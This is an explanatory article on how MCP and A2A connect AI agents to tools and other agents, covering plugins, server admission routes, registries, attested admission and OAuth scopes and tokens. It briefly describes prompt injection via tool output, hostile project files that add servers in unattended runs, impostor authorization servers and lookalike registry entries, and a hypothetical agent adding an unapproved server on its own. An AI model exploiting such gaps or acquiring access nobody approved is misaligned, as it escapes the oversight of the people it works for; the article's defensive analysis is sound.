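# Protocols that connect AI agents to tools and to other agents, and how connections are approved

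## From plugins to shared protocols, and the four decisions each connection involves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) are open standards that AI agents use to work with outside software. An agent here means an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions towards a goal. Agents use MCP to reach tools and data, such as a company's file store, a calendar or a payments service, and A2A to hand work to other agents, often ones that a different company built and runs. Both protocols let running software discover what is available, so developers no longer have to write a separate connector for every pair of systems.

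This convenience complicates permission. When a programmer builds a function into an application, whoever approves the application can know in advance what it can do. An agent that looks up its tools as it works may later have different tools from the ones it had when someone clicked "allow". Anyone responsible for such an agent needs to know what a single human approval covers and what the agent can add later without further approval.

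### How a model uses a tool

A language model on its own only emits text. OpenAI noted when it launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023 that this text may contain useful instructions, but that another process has to follow them. That process is the host, the application that runs the model, holds its connections to outside software and shows the user any approval prompts. Chat apps and code editors with built-in assistants are both hosts.

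The host places a description of each available tool in the text that the model reads. Each description has a name, a sentence or two about what the tool does, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the values the tool takes. When a tool fits the request, the model outputs a structured call with the tool's name and input values. The host runs the function, or forwards the call to the program that runs it, and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then continues and may make another call.

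OpenAI added this pattern to its programming interface on 13 June 2023 under the name "function calling". In an example from OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), a developer describes a weather function that takes a place and a temperature unit. A user asks about the weather in Boston, and the model answers with those two values in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. OpenAI had trained the models to detect when a function was needed and to match the format.

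Before executing a model's call, the host can refuse it or show it to a person. OpenAI advised developers to use this step to ask the user for confirmation before the software sends an email, posts online or buys something, and to take information only from trusted tools. The company already knew of a demonstration in which text returned by a tool steered the model into actions nobody had asked for. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is one reason why the model's choice of a tool is a poor substitute for permission to use it.

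### ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

Plugins were the first large attempt to open a chatbot to other companies' services. A developer wrote two files, a manifest and an API specification. The manifest gave the plugin's name, its sign-in method and the address of the specification, which listed the operations on the developer's server and the data each one expected. According to a guide MIT Sloan wrote for its own community, the user then opened the plugin store, clicked "install" on each plugin, and switched on the ones wanted for the current conversation. Some plugins also required an account on the developer's website. Users installed and removed plugins themselves, and the model picked among the ones they had enabled.

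Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, checked the manifests and specifications of all 268 plugins in ChatGPT's plugin store on 6 June 2023 against a list of ways plugins, users and the platform could harm one another. They then installed and tested the plugins that appeared capable of any of these harms. They found 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help an attacker take over a user's account elsewhere, 12 that could capture requests meant for a different plugin, and six that could hijack the ChatGPT session.

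These counts measure what the plugins could do. The researchers mounted no attacks, and they acknowledged that many of the cases could be bugs or careless design. Still, some cases are hard to excuse. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys. Another, Upskillr, appeared in the store twice, with the same code under two different developers, so users had to guess which was real.

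Two of the study's observations bear on approval. The manifest held separate descriptions for the user and the model, so a developer could tell them different things. Developers could also change a plugin after the store had accepted it. OpenAI's stated policy was to remove plugins that changed, but Iqbal and colleagues found signs, partly anecdotal, that the company did not fully enforce its own restrictions. OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, but most of the findings concerned risks to users.

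OpenAI then withdrew plugins. From 19 March 2024 users could no longer install them or start new conversations with them, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users could build without code, now did everything plugins did. GPTs kept the pairing of manifest and specification under the name "actions". When it launched plugins, OpenAI had predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI, and the one that took hold came from a competitor.

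### MCP and A2A

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released MCP on 25 November 2024. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* credits two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, with creating it, and says the problem was that every new data source needed its own custom connector. The company published the specification with developer kits and ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

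MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application described above. Inside it, an MCP client handles the connection to one server. The MCP server is a program, on the user's own computer or somewhere on the internet, that offers tools and data through the protocol. Anyone can write a server, so its operator may not be the company whose service it reaches. MCP also has no equivalent of the ChatGPT plugin store, where one company reviewed plugins that worked only in its product. An MCP server can work with any host that supports the protocol, and each host's maker decides for itself what checking to do.

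A2A followed on 9 April 2025, when Google announced it with more than 50 partner companies. Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, presented it as a complement to MCP. A client agent formulates a task and a remote agent carries it out, over hours or days if necessary. The client agent chooses the remote agent by reading its Agent Card, a published description of its skills. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the remote agent is opaque, meaning the client sees the task's state and results but not the remote agent's tools, memory or plan. The remote agent will often call MCP servers of its own, so anyone who approves a connection to it also accepts whatever connections it has, without a list of them.

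Both protocols now have the same owner. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects. Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund. Google had moved A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A that August. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026. On 17 August 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which by then had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

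MCP's growth shows up mainly in downloads of its software kits. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) put them at over 97 million a month, and by July 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers reported close to half a billion a month. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so the figures show how much software includes MCP, not how many connections people have approved. Server counts are more useful here. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. The directory inside Claude listed just over 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), so most public servers are missing from the list that a Claude user would normally browse.

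The usual figure for A2A's adoption is the number of organisations that support it, which Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) puts at more than 150. Stated support is weaker evidence than use, but there are also named deployments. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. The same announcement lists as a strength that agents can discover one another and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff", but this is also the difficulty for anyone who has to approve connections.

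### One MCP exchange, step by step

The current revision of MCP is named for its date, 2026-07-28. The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, where a request names a method and gives its parameters, and the reply repeats the request's ID.

A client may begin with `server/discover`, which returns the server's identity, the protocol versions it supports and the kinds of feature it offers. Every server has to answer this request, but no client has to send it. The client then sends `tools/list`. Suppose that a company runs a server for expense claims. Its reply would include an entry like this invented one:

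```json
{
  "name": "submit_claim",
  "description": "Submit an expense claim for payment",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string" },
      "receipt_id": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "currency", "receipt_id"]
  }
}
```

The host passes the entry to the model. An employee asks the agent to claim for a train ticket, the model selects the tool, and the client sends a `tools/call` request:

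```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    },
    "name": "submit_claim",
    "arguments": {
      "amount": 42.5,
      "currency": "GBP",
      "receipt_id": "r-881"
    }
  }
}
```

The server carries out the call and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. If the server needs something more, such as a cost code or a confirmation from the user, it can return an `input_required` result with a question. The host asks the user, and the client resends the call with the answer. In MCP, the server's request for input is called elicitation.

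The call does not record whether a person agreed to it, so a server that receives the request above cannot tell whether the employee read the amount and clicked a button or was away from the desk. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tools, describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It adds that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" in capitals marks a strong recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The overview of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification*, was stricter. It said that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but noted that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, which leaves enforcement to the host.

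### What becoming stateless changed

Until July 2026, an MCP client opened a connection by sending an `initialize` message, and the server could reply with a session number that every later request had to include. The session tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the number, which was awkward for operators who run many copies behind a single address. To make the protocol "stateless", the new revision drops both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now includes its own protocol version and a statement of what the client can handle, so any copy of the server can answer it. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the release candidate, shows the old and new forms of a request side by side.

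Developers wanted the change for reliability and scale, but it also affects approval. Without an opening message, connecting to a server is no longer an event in the protocol. A connection is now an entry in the host's settings and, if the server requires one, a stored credential. Anyone who wants to know what an agent is connected to has to check those places, since there is no open session to inspect.

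The rules for tool lists also became stricter. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the list no longer varies from one connection to the next, and a server may not change it as a side effect of another request, for example by revealing more tools after the agent calls a particular one. The list may still depend on the credential sent with the request, and it may change over time. Servers now also state how long a client may keep a copy of the list (five minutes in the specification's example), so a host can briefly use an outdated copy.

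A server that has to keep data between calls, such as a half-finished claim, now gives the model a reference number to send back with the next call. The specification recommends that the server check the caller's permission each time, because knowing the number should not be enough to open the claim. Requests sent over the web also repeat the method and the tool's name in their headers, the short labels in front of a message. A gateway, an intermediary that an organisation places between its agents and outside servers, can therefore block `submit_claim` by name without reading the contents of the call.

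Hosts and servers will not all switch at once. The maintainers have set a minimum of twelve months between declaring a feature obsolete and removing it, and an organisation is likely to run old-style and new-style connections side by side for some time.

### Access in plain words

Many servers hold private data and must identify the user each request is made for. For this, MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow access" pages on the web. OAuth lets an application use a person's account at a service without having that person's password.

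In the expense example, the host opens a browser page on the authorization server, which checks identities and issues permissions for the finance service. The employee signs in and sees a consent screen that names the application and lists what it wants to do. Each item corresponds to a scope, a named permission such as `claims:read` or `claims:write`. If the employee agrees, the authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to its later requests. Until the token expires, the server accepts it as proof of permission within the stated scopes, even from someone who stole it.

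The consent screen appears before the agent makes any calls. The employee agrees to let the agent write claims in general, so the same token works for a £42.50 train ticket and a £4,000 flight.

Applications must also be identified to the authorization server, and traditionally a developer registered each one by hand. That does not work when any host may connect to any server. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) describes the replacement, in which the client identifies itself with a web address that leads to a description of the application. This removes the manual work, but also a point at which a human administrator used to notice a new application. Some servers need no token. A server that runs on the user's own computer usually works with the rights the user's account already has.

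### The four decisions

An agent's use of an outside capability depends on four decisions, which are easy to mistake for one because a well-designed product can combine them in a single click.

| Decision | What it settles | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Whether the agent may learn that the capability exists | The registry, directory or settings file that the agent or its user can search |
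| Connecting | Whether the host may use this server or remote agent at all | The host's list of admitted servers and agents |
| Authority | What the agent may do there, and on whose behalf | The access token and its scopes, or the rights of the user's account |
| Calling | Whether this call may go ahead with these values | The host, just before it sends the call |

Approving one of these four decisions does not settle the others. An agent may find a server that its host will not let it connect to. It may be connected to the finance system with a token that only permits reading. ChatGPT plugins involved people in all four decisions: OpenAI's reviewers decided what appeared in the store, the user installed each plugin and signed in where necessary, and OpenAI required developers to add a confirmation step for requests that might change the user's data. MCP and A2A do not specify who makes these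 decisions or when.

In a cautious set-up for the train ticket example, the employee makes every decision herself. She finds the finance server in the company's directory and adds it to her assistant. She signs in, reads the consent screen and agrees to `claims:write`. When the model has prepared the call, the host shows her the amount and the receipt, and she approves.

In many companies she would make only the last of these decisions. Claude now lets an administrator authorise a server once for the whole organisation. Employees inherit access through their existing groups, and the connection is in place when they first log in. The administrator decided months earlier that the finance server was acceptable and what authority it should have, without considering any particular claim. The employee may have made even the last decision in advance. If she once chose "always allow" for `submit_claim`,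 that approval covers today's claim and later ones, whatever the amount.

Now suppose the ticket was priced in Swiss francs and the finance server accepts only pounds. The agent searches a public registry, finds a currency converter, adds it to the host's list and calls it. The converter requires no sign-in, so no consent screen appears. A host that lets its agent do this ignores the specification's advice to keep a human in the loop, but no message would fail as a result. Nobody has made any of the four decisions about the converter. At most, someone once turned on a setting that lets the agent add servers by itself, without knowing that the converter existed.

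## Finding and adding a new server

The agent found the currency converter by searching a registry, which lists servers and how to connect to each. An agent can also get a server because a user adds it, a project's files list it, or a marketplace bundle includes it. In each case, someone or something must decide whether the host may use the server at all, a decision called admission. The routes differ in what the person deciding can see and in how many later servers the same decision admits. An approval that also covers later additions or actions is a standing approval, and some common settings create one without making that obvious.

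Two widely used hosts show most of the ways to add a server: Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which runs GitHub Copilot and other agents. The table draws on Anthropic's reference page for MCP in Claude Code and VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, both as of November 2026. Its last row comes from Docker's *Dynamic MCP*, the guide to a feature that lets agents add servers themselves.

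| Route | Who approves | What that person sees | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's settings, Claude Code | The user | The address or command they typed | Until they remove the server |
| User's settings or a marketplace, VS Code | The user, when the server first starts | A dialog that links to the server's configuration | Until the configuration changes or the user resets trust |
| Project file, Claude Code | The user in an interactive session, nobody in an automated run | A prompt about the project's servers | Until the user resets the project's choices |
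| Project file, VS Code | Whoever trusts the folder | A question about the folder | Until someone removes the folder from the trusted list |
| Plugin, Claude Code | Whoever enables the plugin | The plugin, with no separate question about its servers | Until someone disables or removes the plugin |
| Agent's request, Docker | Nobody, unless the host asks before the call or the server needs a sign-in | The agent's call, if the host shows it | The current session |

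### Servers that a user adds

To add a server in Claude Code, the user types a command containing the server's web address or, for a server that runs on the user's own computer, the command that starts it. Typing the command counts as approval, so Claude Code doesn't ask any further question. It makes the server available only in the current project unless the user chooses all projects. Claude Code then confirms that it has saved the entry, but it has not tested the credentials or shown the user any tools.

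According to VS Code's guide to adding servers, VS Code asks for approval again when a server first starts. A dialog asks whether the user trusts the server and links to its configuration, which contains an address or a launch command. VS Code starts the server and discovers its tools only after the user agrees, so the user cannot take the tools into account when deciding. The dialog reappears if the configuration changes, but it does not appear if the user starts the server from inside the configuration file.

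The code a server runs can change even if its configuration stays the same. The standard example in VS Code's documentation is Playwright, a server that controls a web browser. Its launch command ends in `@latest`, which fetches the newest published version, so a user who trusts that command is also trusting future releases.

Some applications pick up servers that were added in another application. Servers that a user has added on the Claude website appear automatically in Claude Code when the user logs in with the same account. On some accounts, Anthropic also supplies a document-writing server that nobody added. VS Code picks up servers from GitHub Copilot's command-line tool by default, and it can also read the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf if the user turns that on.

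When a user removes a server, Claude Code deletes the stored access token but does not cancel it with the service that issued it. To cancel the token, where the service allows it, the user has to log out of the server before removing it.

### Servers that come with a project

Software teams often keep a list of MCP servers in a file inside the project, such as `.mcp.json`, so that everyone who works on the code gets the same tools. Someone who downloads a project also gets its server list, which a stranger may have written, and an entry can include a command that runs on the downloader's machine.

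In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user before it uses servers defined by a project. It ignores approvals in the project's shared settings until the user trusts the folder, so a downloaded project cannot approve its own servers before then. After that, it reads those approvals, so a user who trusts the folder without opening its settings may also be accepting the project author's choice of servers.

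Claude Code loads the project's servers without an approval prompt when nobody can answer one, as in runs started by a script, programs built on Anthropic's software kit for agents, and most cloud sessions. If a company runs Claude Code automatically on each proposed change to its code, anyone who can get an edited `.mcp.json` into such a run can add a server. Anthropic lists ways to prevent this, including a start-up option that ignores the project's file and loads only the servers named in the command.

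Claude Code also limits what a project's file can take from the user's machine. The file can refer to stored values such as passwords and keys, but Claude Code leaves Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials blank if the file would send them to a remote server. It still sends a key stored under an ordinary name such as `API_KEY`. If the project and the user's general settings both define a server with the same name, Claude Code uses the project's definition and warns about the conflict in its server list.

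VS Code relies on a broader approval that covers a whole project folder. When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor starts in Restricted Mode, which blocks the project's code from running automatically. The user can then trust the folder from a banner. As of June 2026, VS Code's guide still described a separate dialog for servers defined in a project. By November, trusting the folder also approved these servers, and VS Code's security guide warned that they can start without a separate prompt. Copilot's command-line tool similarly loads a project's servers only after the user has trusted the folder, according to GitHub's *Understanding MCP Servers*.

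Folder trust lasts until someone withdraws it, and VS Code's *Workspace Trust* explains that it extends to every subfolder. A developer who trusts her whole `projects` folder therefore also allows the servers in anything she later downloads into it. Agents do not run in Restricted Mode, so people who want an agent's help with unfamiliar code must first trust the folder, which also allows its servers. VS Code advises them to read the commands in the project's MCP configuration beforehand but does not require it.

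Narrower approvals have drawbacks too. Cursor, another code editor, ties the approval of a project's servers to the folder's exact location, according to a reply in the forum thread *MCP servers are not enabled/authenticated in new worktree agents (OAuth)*. Developers who run several agents at once often give each one its own working copy of the project. Cursor treats each copy as a new project and requires approval again, which the thread calls impractical.

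### Marketplaces and bundles

A plugin for a coding agent is a single download that can bundle skills (written instructions for particular kinds of task), scripts that run at set moments, and MCP servers. In Claude Code, the user agrees to the plugin as a whole. Enabling it starts its servers, which reconnect at the start of later sessions. The usual command for inspecting a server hides the launch command of a plugin's local servers, which might contain credentials. A user who wants to know what the plugin runs therefore has to find and read its files on disk.

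Marketplaces that list servers individually show more about each one. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* tells new users to search the GitHub Feed, open the server's details, check its publisher and launch command, install it, and read any trust or sign-in prompts before accepting them. The value of a listing depends on who selects the entries. Installing a server looks much the same in GitHub's own registry as in Smithery, which accepts submissions from anyone. But UpGuard counted about 57 servers in GitHub's registry, all of them official, and more than 3,500 in Smithery, 92% of which it classed as unverified.

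### How an agent adds a server through Docker

Docker makes software that runs programs in containers, which separate them from the rest of the computer. Its MCP Gateway stands between an agent and a catalogue of servers, and Dynamic MCP adds a few tools with which the agent can change its own set of servers. Docker labels the feature experimental but switches it on by default. An addition works like this:

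1. The user connects a host, such as Claude Desktop or VS Code, to the gateway. The agent receives the management tools alongside any servers the user has already chosen.
2. The agent calls `mcp-find` with a search term, such as "currency", and gets back the matching servers with their details.
3. It calls `mcp-add` to add one of them. The gateway downloads the server and starts it in a container.
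4. If the server needs settings, the agent can enter them with `mcp-config-set`. If it needs a sign-in, the gateway asks the user to complete one.
5. The agent uses the new tools in the same conversation, with no restart. It can drop the server with `mcp-remove`. Otherwise the server goes when the session ends.

Docker (2025) demonstrated the feature with two servers. The server for the search engine DuckDuckGo needed no configuration, so the gateway downloaded and started it, and the agent ran a search. The server for Notion, an app for notes and documents, needed access to the user's account, so the gateway prompted the user to authorise it through OAuth.

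In the second case, a person steps in because the server needs a credential. On the OAuth page, that person decides whether to authorize an application to use the Notion account. The page would not appear for a server that needs no credential, even if the agent then sent that server confidential text. A currency converter that receives only "42.50 CHF" gets little information, but a translation or document-formatting server with no sign-in might receive an entire contract.

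One human check can remain at step 3, because the call to `mcp-add` is itself a tool call. VS Code, for example, asks the user to approve such calls by default, and the prompt shows which server the agent is trying to add. If the user chooses "always allow", she approves every server in the catalogue in advance. Docker gave the total in its launch post as more than 270 servers in one place and more than 230 in another. The `mcp-exec` tool creates a similar problem, because it runs any other tool in the session by name. A host that stores approvals by tool name may treat permission for `mcp-exec` as permission for all of them.

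Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* documents a variant in Docker's own agent software, Docker Agent. It offers only remote servers, sorted into those that need OAuth and those that need no authentication, and leaves out servers that need an API key from the user. When the agent enables an OAuth server, the call waits until the user agrees or cancels. Docker Agent then stores the resulting token in the operating system's keyring and reuses it in later runs, so the user doesn't have to sign in again as long as the token works.

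Whoever configures Docker Agent can limit which servers it can enable with a list of allowed servers, a list of blocked ones, or both. With neither, the agent can enable any server in the built-in catalogue, which changes with each software release. A blocklist alone doesn't stop the agent from enabling servers added in the next release. Docker's sample configuration instructs the model to "be conservative" and enable only the servers it needs, but the model may not follow that instruction, whereas the software enforces the lists. Docker also recommends setting explicit permissions on the agent's other tools, so that data cannot leave unnoticed through a badly chosen server.

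### How tool search differs

Several products also let an agent search for tools without adding any servers. Claude Code does this by default. At the start of a session, it gives the model the names of the available tools and each server's general instructions. It provides full descriptions and input schemas only when the model searches for a tool that fits the task.

Tool search covers only servers that the user's settings, a project file, a plugin or an administrator has already provided. If none of these servers converts currencies, the agent won't find a tool that does. Tool search therefore changes what the model reads, but not which servers are admitted. Docker's `mcp-find` searches a catalogue that includes servers nobody has chosen yet, and `mcp-add` adds one.

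Product announcements tend to use "discovery" for both finding new servers and finding tools on servers already added. Docker's gateway does both, as it can find new servers and also keep an added server's tools out of the model's context until they are needed. Someone assessing a product can tell the two apart by removing a server from the settings and asking the agent for one of that server's tools. If the agent still gets the tool, the search reaches beyond the admitted servers.

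### What the MCP Registry verifies

Model Context Protocol (2025) launched an official registry in September 2025 as a central place for server maintainers to publish "self-reported information". This information is meant for marketplaces and private registries to build on. The registry was still a preview in November 2026. Each entry contains a name, a description, instructions for running the server, and the location of the package or the address of the remote service, but the registry doesn't store server code.

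The registry verifies who may use a name. Model Context Protocol's guide for publishers describes two kinds of proof. Someone who signs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice/`. To publish under a name based on a web domain, the publisher puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, then signs the login request with the matching private key. Only the owners of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. Ordinary members used to be able to as well, which let them overwrite the organisation's entries.

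A verified name shows who controls an entry. The registry leaves it to others to check whether the server is safe and does what its description says. Model Context Protocol assigns security scanning to the services that host the packages and to the marketplaces that copy the list. Under its moderation policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but they keep servers with security vulnerabilities or other known kinds of weakness. A removed entry normally stays readable with the status "deleted", and a marketplace has to notice the change and act on it.

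The check on names also does little against lookalikes. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from a bank's can prove control of that domain and pass the check. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* found that such imitation remains a problem even though publishers are authenticated. SafeDep also found only 1,691 distinct packages behind far more entries, because publishers' automated builds submit the same server repeatedly. An agent searching such a list would have to pick the right entry out of many near-copies.

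Servers published in good faith can also be dangerous. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined more than 19,000 code repositories of MCP servers and estimated that 3.1% to 8.6% contain exploitable vulnerabilities. An agent that picked ten of them at random would have a 27% to 59% chance of including at least one vulnerable server. Agents do not pick at random, and popular servers may be better maintained, so the real risk could be lower, but the registry's verification would not reduce it.

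The maintainers expect marketplaces to copy the official registry, perhaps once an hour, and to add their own checks and ratings. They do not intend hosts to read the registry directly, but according to GitHub's guide, Copilot's command-line tool can install servers directly from it.

### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the host require a signed statement before it uses a server. In Metere's system, built for a security-hardened agent host called Enclawed, the server publishes a short document at a fixed address on its website. The document contains the server's name, its publisher's name and a clearance, which is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. A signer confirms the document with a cryptographic signature. The host keeps its own list of signers' public keys, called the trust root, and locks that list when it starts.

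Before the first tool call, the host fetches the document and runs a series of checks, rejecting the server at the first failure. The document must be for an MCP server and have a signature. The signer's key must be in the trust root, must not have expired, and must have permission to vouch for the stated clearance. The signature must be valid. Next, the server's clearance must rank at least as high as the level the host requires. In the default scheme, PUBLIC has rank 0, INTERNAL rank 1 and CONFIDENTIAL rank 2, so a converter cleared for PUBLIC fails when the host requires INTERNAL. Finally, if the document lists the web addresses it applies to, the server's address must be among them.

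Even after a server is admitted, the host allows calls only to the tools that the operator has listed for that server, and refuses any other call before anything reaches the network. The host also refuses to use a server that has no entry in its own records, and it logs each decision. In the strict version of Enclawed, a failed check blocks the connection, while the open version issues a warning and may go ahead.

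Metere tested the gate with disguised versions of forbidden tool names and with forged or altered documents. In the hand-written tests, the gate rejected all 31 disguised names and all 12 invalid documents, and accepted two valid ones. A small language model then generated 27,025 more tool names and 14,378 more forgeries, and the gate rejected them all.

These numbers are less impressive than they look because the gate accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches the list, and the model that wrote the forgeries had no signing key. Correct code was bound to reject them all. The tests are useful for catching mistakes in that code, and they showed that an earlier version did not tie a document to the server's address.

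A valid document proves that a signer the host's operator already trusts vouched for this server's identity and clearance. It contains no fingerprint of the server's code or its tool descriptions, so whoever runs a signed server could replace both and keep the document. Metere acknowledges that an admitted server can misbehave within its permitted tools, and lists revoking a single document as future work. For now, a document signed by mistake stays valid until the signer's key expires or the host's operator removes that key from the trust root. Removing the key also invalidates every other document signed with it. The operator can still delete the server's entry from the host's records.

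Even when a new server comes with a signed document, an operator must add it to the host's records and choose its tools. The operator relies on the signer for the server's clearance, which sets how sensitive the data sent to it may be. Keeping a signer's key in the trust root therefore means approving in advance the clearances that signer issues later. Whether that is acceptable depends on how carefully the signer works, which cannot be judged from the signature.

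The other difficulty is adoption. Public servers do not publish these documents, and that includes Google's Gmail server, the case Metere built the system for. Enclawed makes an exception to admit the Gmail server, accepting a connector that ships with the host under its own signature in place of the missing document. In a live test against Gmail, the host allowed a permitted tool and blocked one that was not on the list. The protection in that test came from an operator's choice of server and tools, which any host could offer without a new standard.

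### Should agents add their own servers?

Docker gives two reasons for the feature. The first is that adding a server by hand is inconvenient, since a developer typically has to leave the conversation, edit a settings file, restart the agent and check whether the tools have appeared. The second is that tool descriptions alone can add hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to what a model has to read. An agent that adds servers as needed can leave out most of those descriptions.

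The second argument applies equally to tool search, since Claude Code keeps unused descriptions out of the model's context without letting the model add servers. That leaves easier set-up as the argument specific to agent-led addition, and it matters for people who do varied work and can't predict which services they will need. Agent-led addition may also be more secure, because servers added through Docker last only for the session. Someone who adds twenty servers by hand over a year and removes none gives the agent more standing access than someone who lets it use three for an afternoon.

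Docker also says that it builds, signs and maintains all the servers in its catalogue, and that they run in containers with restricted resources. This is much more than the official registry offers. It helps less with remote servers such as Notion's, because the software that handles the data runs on somebody else's machines, where a container on the user's computer cannot restrict it.

The objection to letting an agent add any server in its catalogue is that whoever adds entries to the catalogue then decides what the agent can reach, usually without knowing who uses the agent or what data they hold. Docker's gateway also accepts private catalogues, which a company can fill with servers from the community registry. If a company copied that registry automatically, a stranger's entry could be available to its agents within hours of being published, before anyone at the company had seen it.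 A company can avoid this by choosing a short list of allowed servers in advance and letting the agent decide only when to use them. This keeps most of the convenience for work whose needs are predictable.

Reliance on one catalogue also concentrates risk, as a security flaw at Smithery showed in 2025. Besides listing servers, Smithery hosted many of them for their developers. Researchers at GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found on 10 June that a submitted server could read files on the machine that built it. One file held a credential with far broader permissions than it needed. Anyone holding it could access 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run code on them. On one server, the researchers captured a request containing a client's API key. They concluded that the same method could have exposed the secrets of thousands of clients.

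GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed its fix the day after. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, so the case shows only how far an attack could have spread. People who had added Smithery's servers by hand were just as exposed as those whose agents had added them, so the case is not a specific argument against letting agents add servers. Someone could have carefully approved five servers from five different developers without learning that a single credential controlled all five.

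## Granting access with scopes and tokens

Admission lets a host contact a server, but the agent's credentials determine what it can read or change there. For servers reached over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out how a client obtains those credentials using a subset of OAuth. Most checks in this procedure keep tokens from reaching the wrong software. A person is asked to approve access only on the consent page, which several common arrangements skip.

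### From refusal to consent page

Suppose the employee with the train ticket has just added the finance server. Her host has no token for it, so its first request goes out without one, and the server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://finance.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="claims:read"
```

401 is the web's standard code for a missing or invalid credential. The header below it gives the scope the request needs and the address of a document about the server. That document lists one or more authorization servers. The client picks one and fetches its metadata, a second document with the addresses for signing in and getting tokens.

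The finance server therefore determines where the employee signs in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious server can fill these documents with addresses inside a company's own network, so that a client running there fetches pages the attacker cannot reach directly. It advises clients to block private addresses.

A server could also send the client to an impostor authorization server. Every authorization server has an identifying address, called its issuer. The client must reject metadata that lists a different issuer from the address used to look it up. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a document fetched from `attacker.example` that lists `honest.example` as its issuer, which the client must discard.

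The client also needs an ID that the authorization server accepts. Earlier versions of MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client submitted its name and other details and automatically received an ID. The authorization server usually had no way to check the name. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in services, adds that attackers could flood the server with registration requests. The July 2026 revision deprecates this method. It still works, but a future version will remove it, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

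Its replacement uses a web address as the client's ID, and a Client ID Metadata Document is published at that address. The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside matches the address, and reads the application's name and the addresses to which the server may send the user back. Only someone who controls a domain such as `app.example.com` can publish there, so the name on the consent page is now tied to a domain. An authorization server for sensitive data can accept only domains it trusts, while one for an open service can accept any.

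However, a domain does not identify the program running on the employee's laptop. Desktop applications usually receive the authorization server's reply at `localhost`, which means "this computer". Another program on the same machine can present the genuine application's ID and wait for the reply, and the employee would see the genuine name on the consent page. Authorization servers must display the host name of the return address, but that helps little when the genuine application also uses `localhost`.

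Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) says clients should prefer a pre-registered ID if they have one. Pre-registered credentials belong to the authorization server that issued them. If the finance server later switches to another authorization server, a client with a pre-registered ID should display an error, which gives a person a chance to ask why the authorization server changed. A client that uses a metadata document can send the employee to sign in at the new authorization server, because the document works with any of them.

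### From consent page to call

Once the employee agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time authorization code, which the client exchanges for an access token. Anyone who gets the code first can try to exchange it, so the server must refuse any return address that does not exactly match one the client has listed.

Another safeguard, PKCE, protects codes that leak anyway. The client generates a secret before it opens the browser, sends only a scrambled form of it, and reveals the secret when it redeems the code. A thief who has the code but not the secret cannot redeem it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to stop if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for PKCE.

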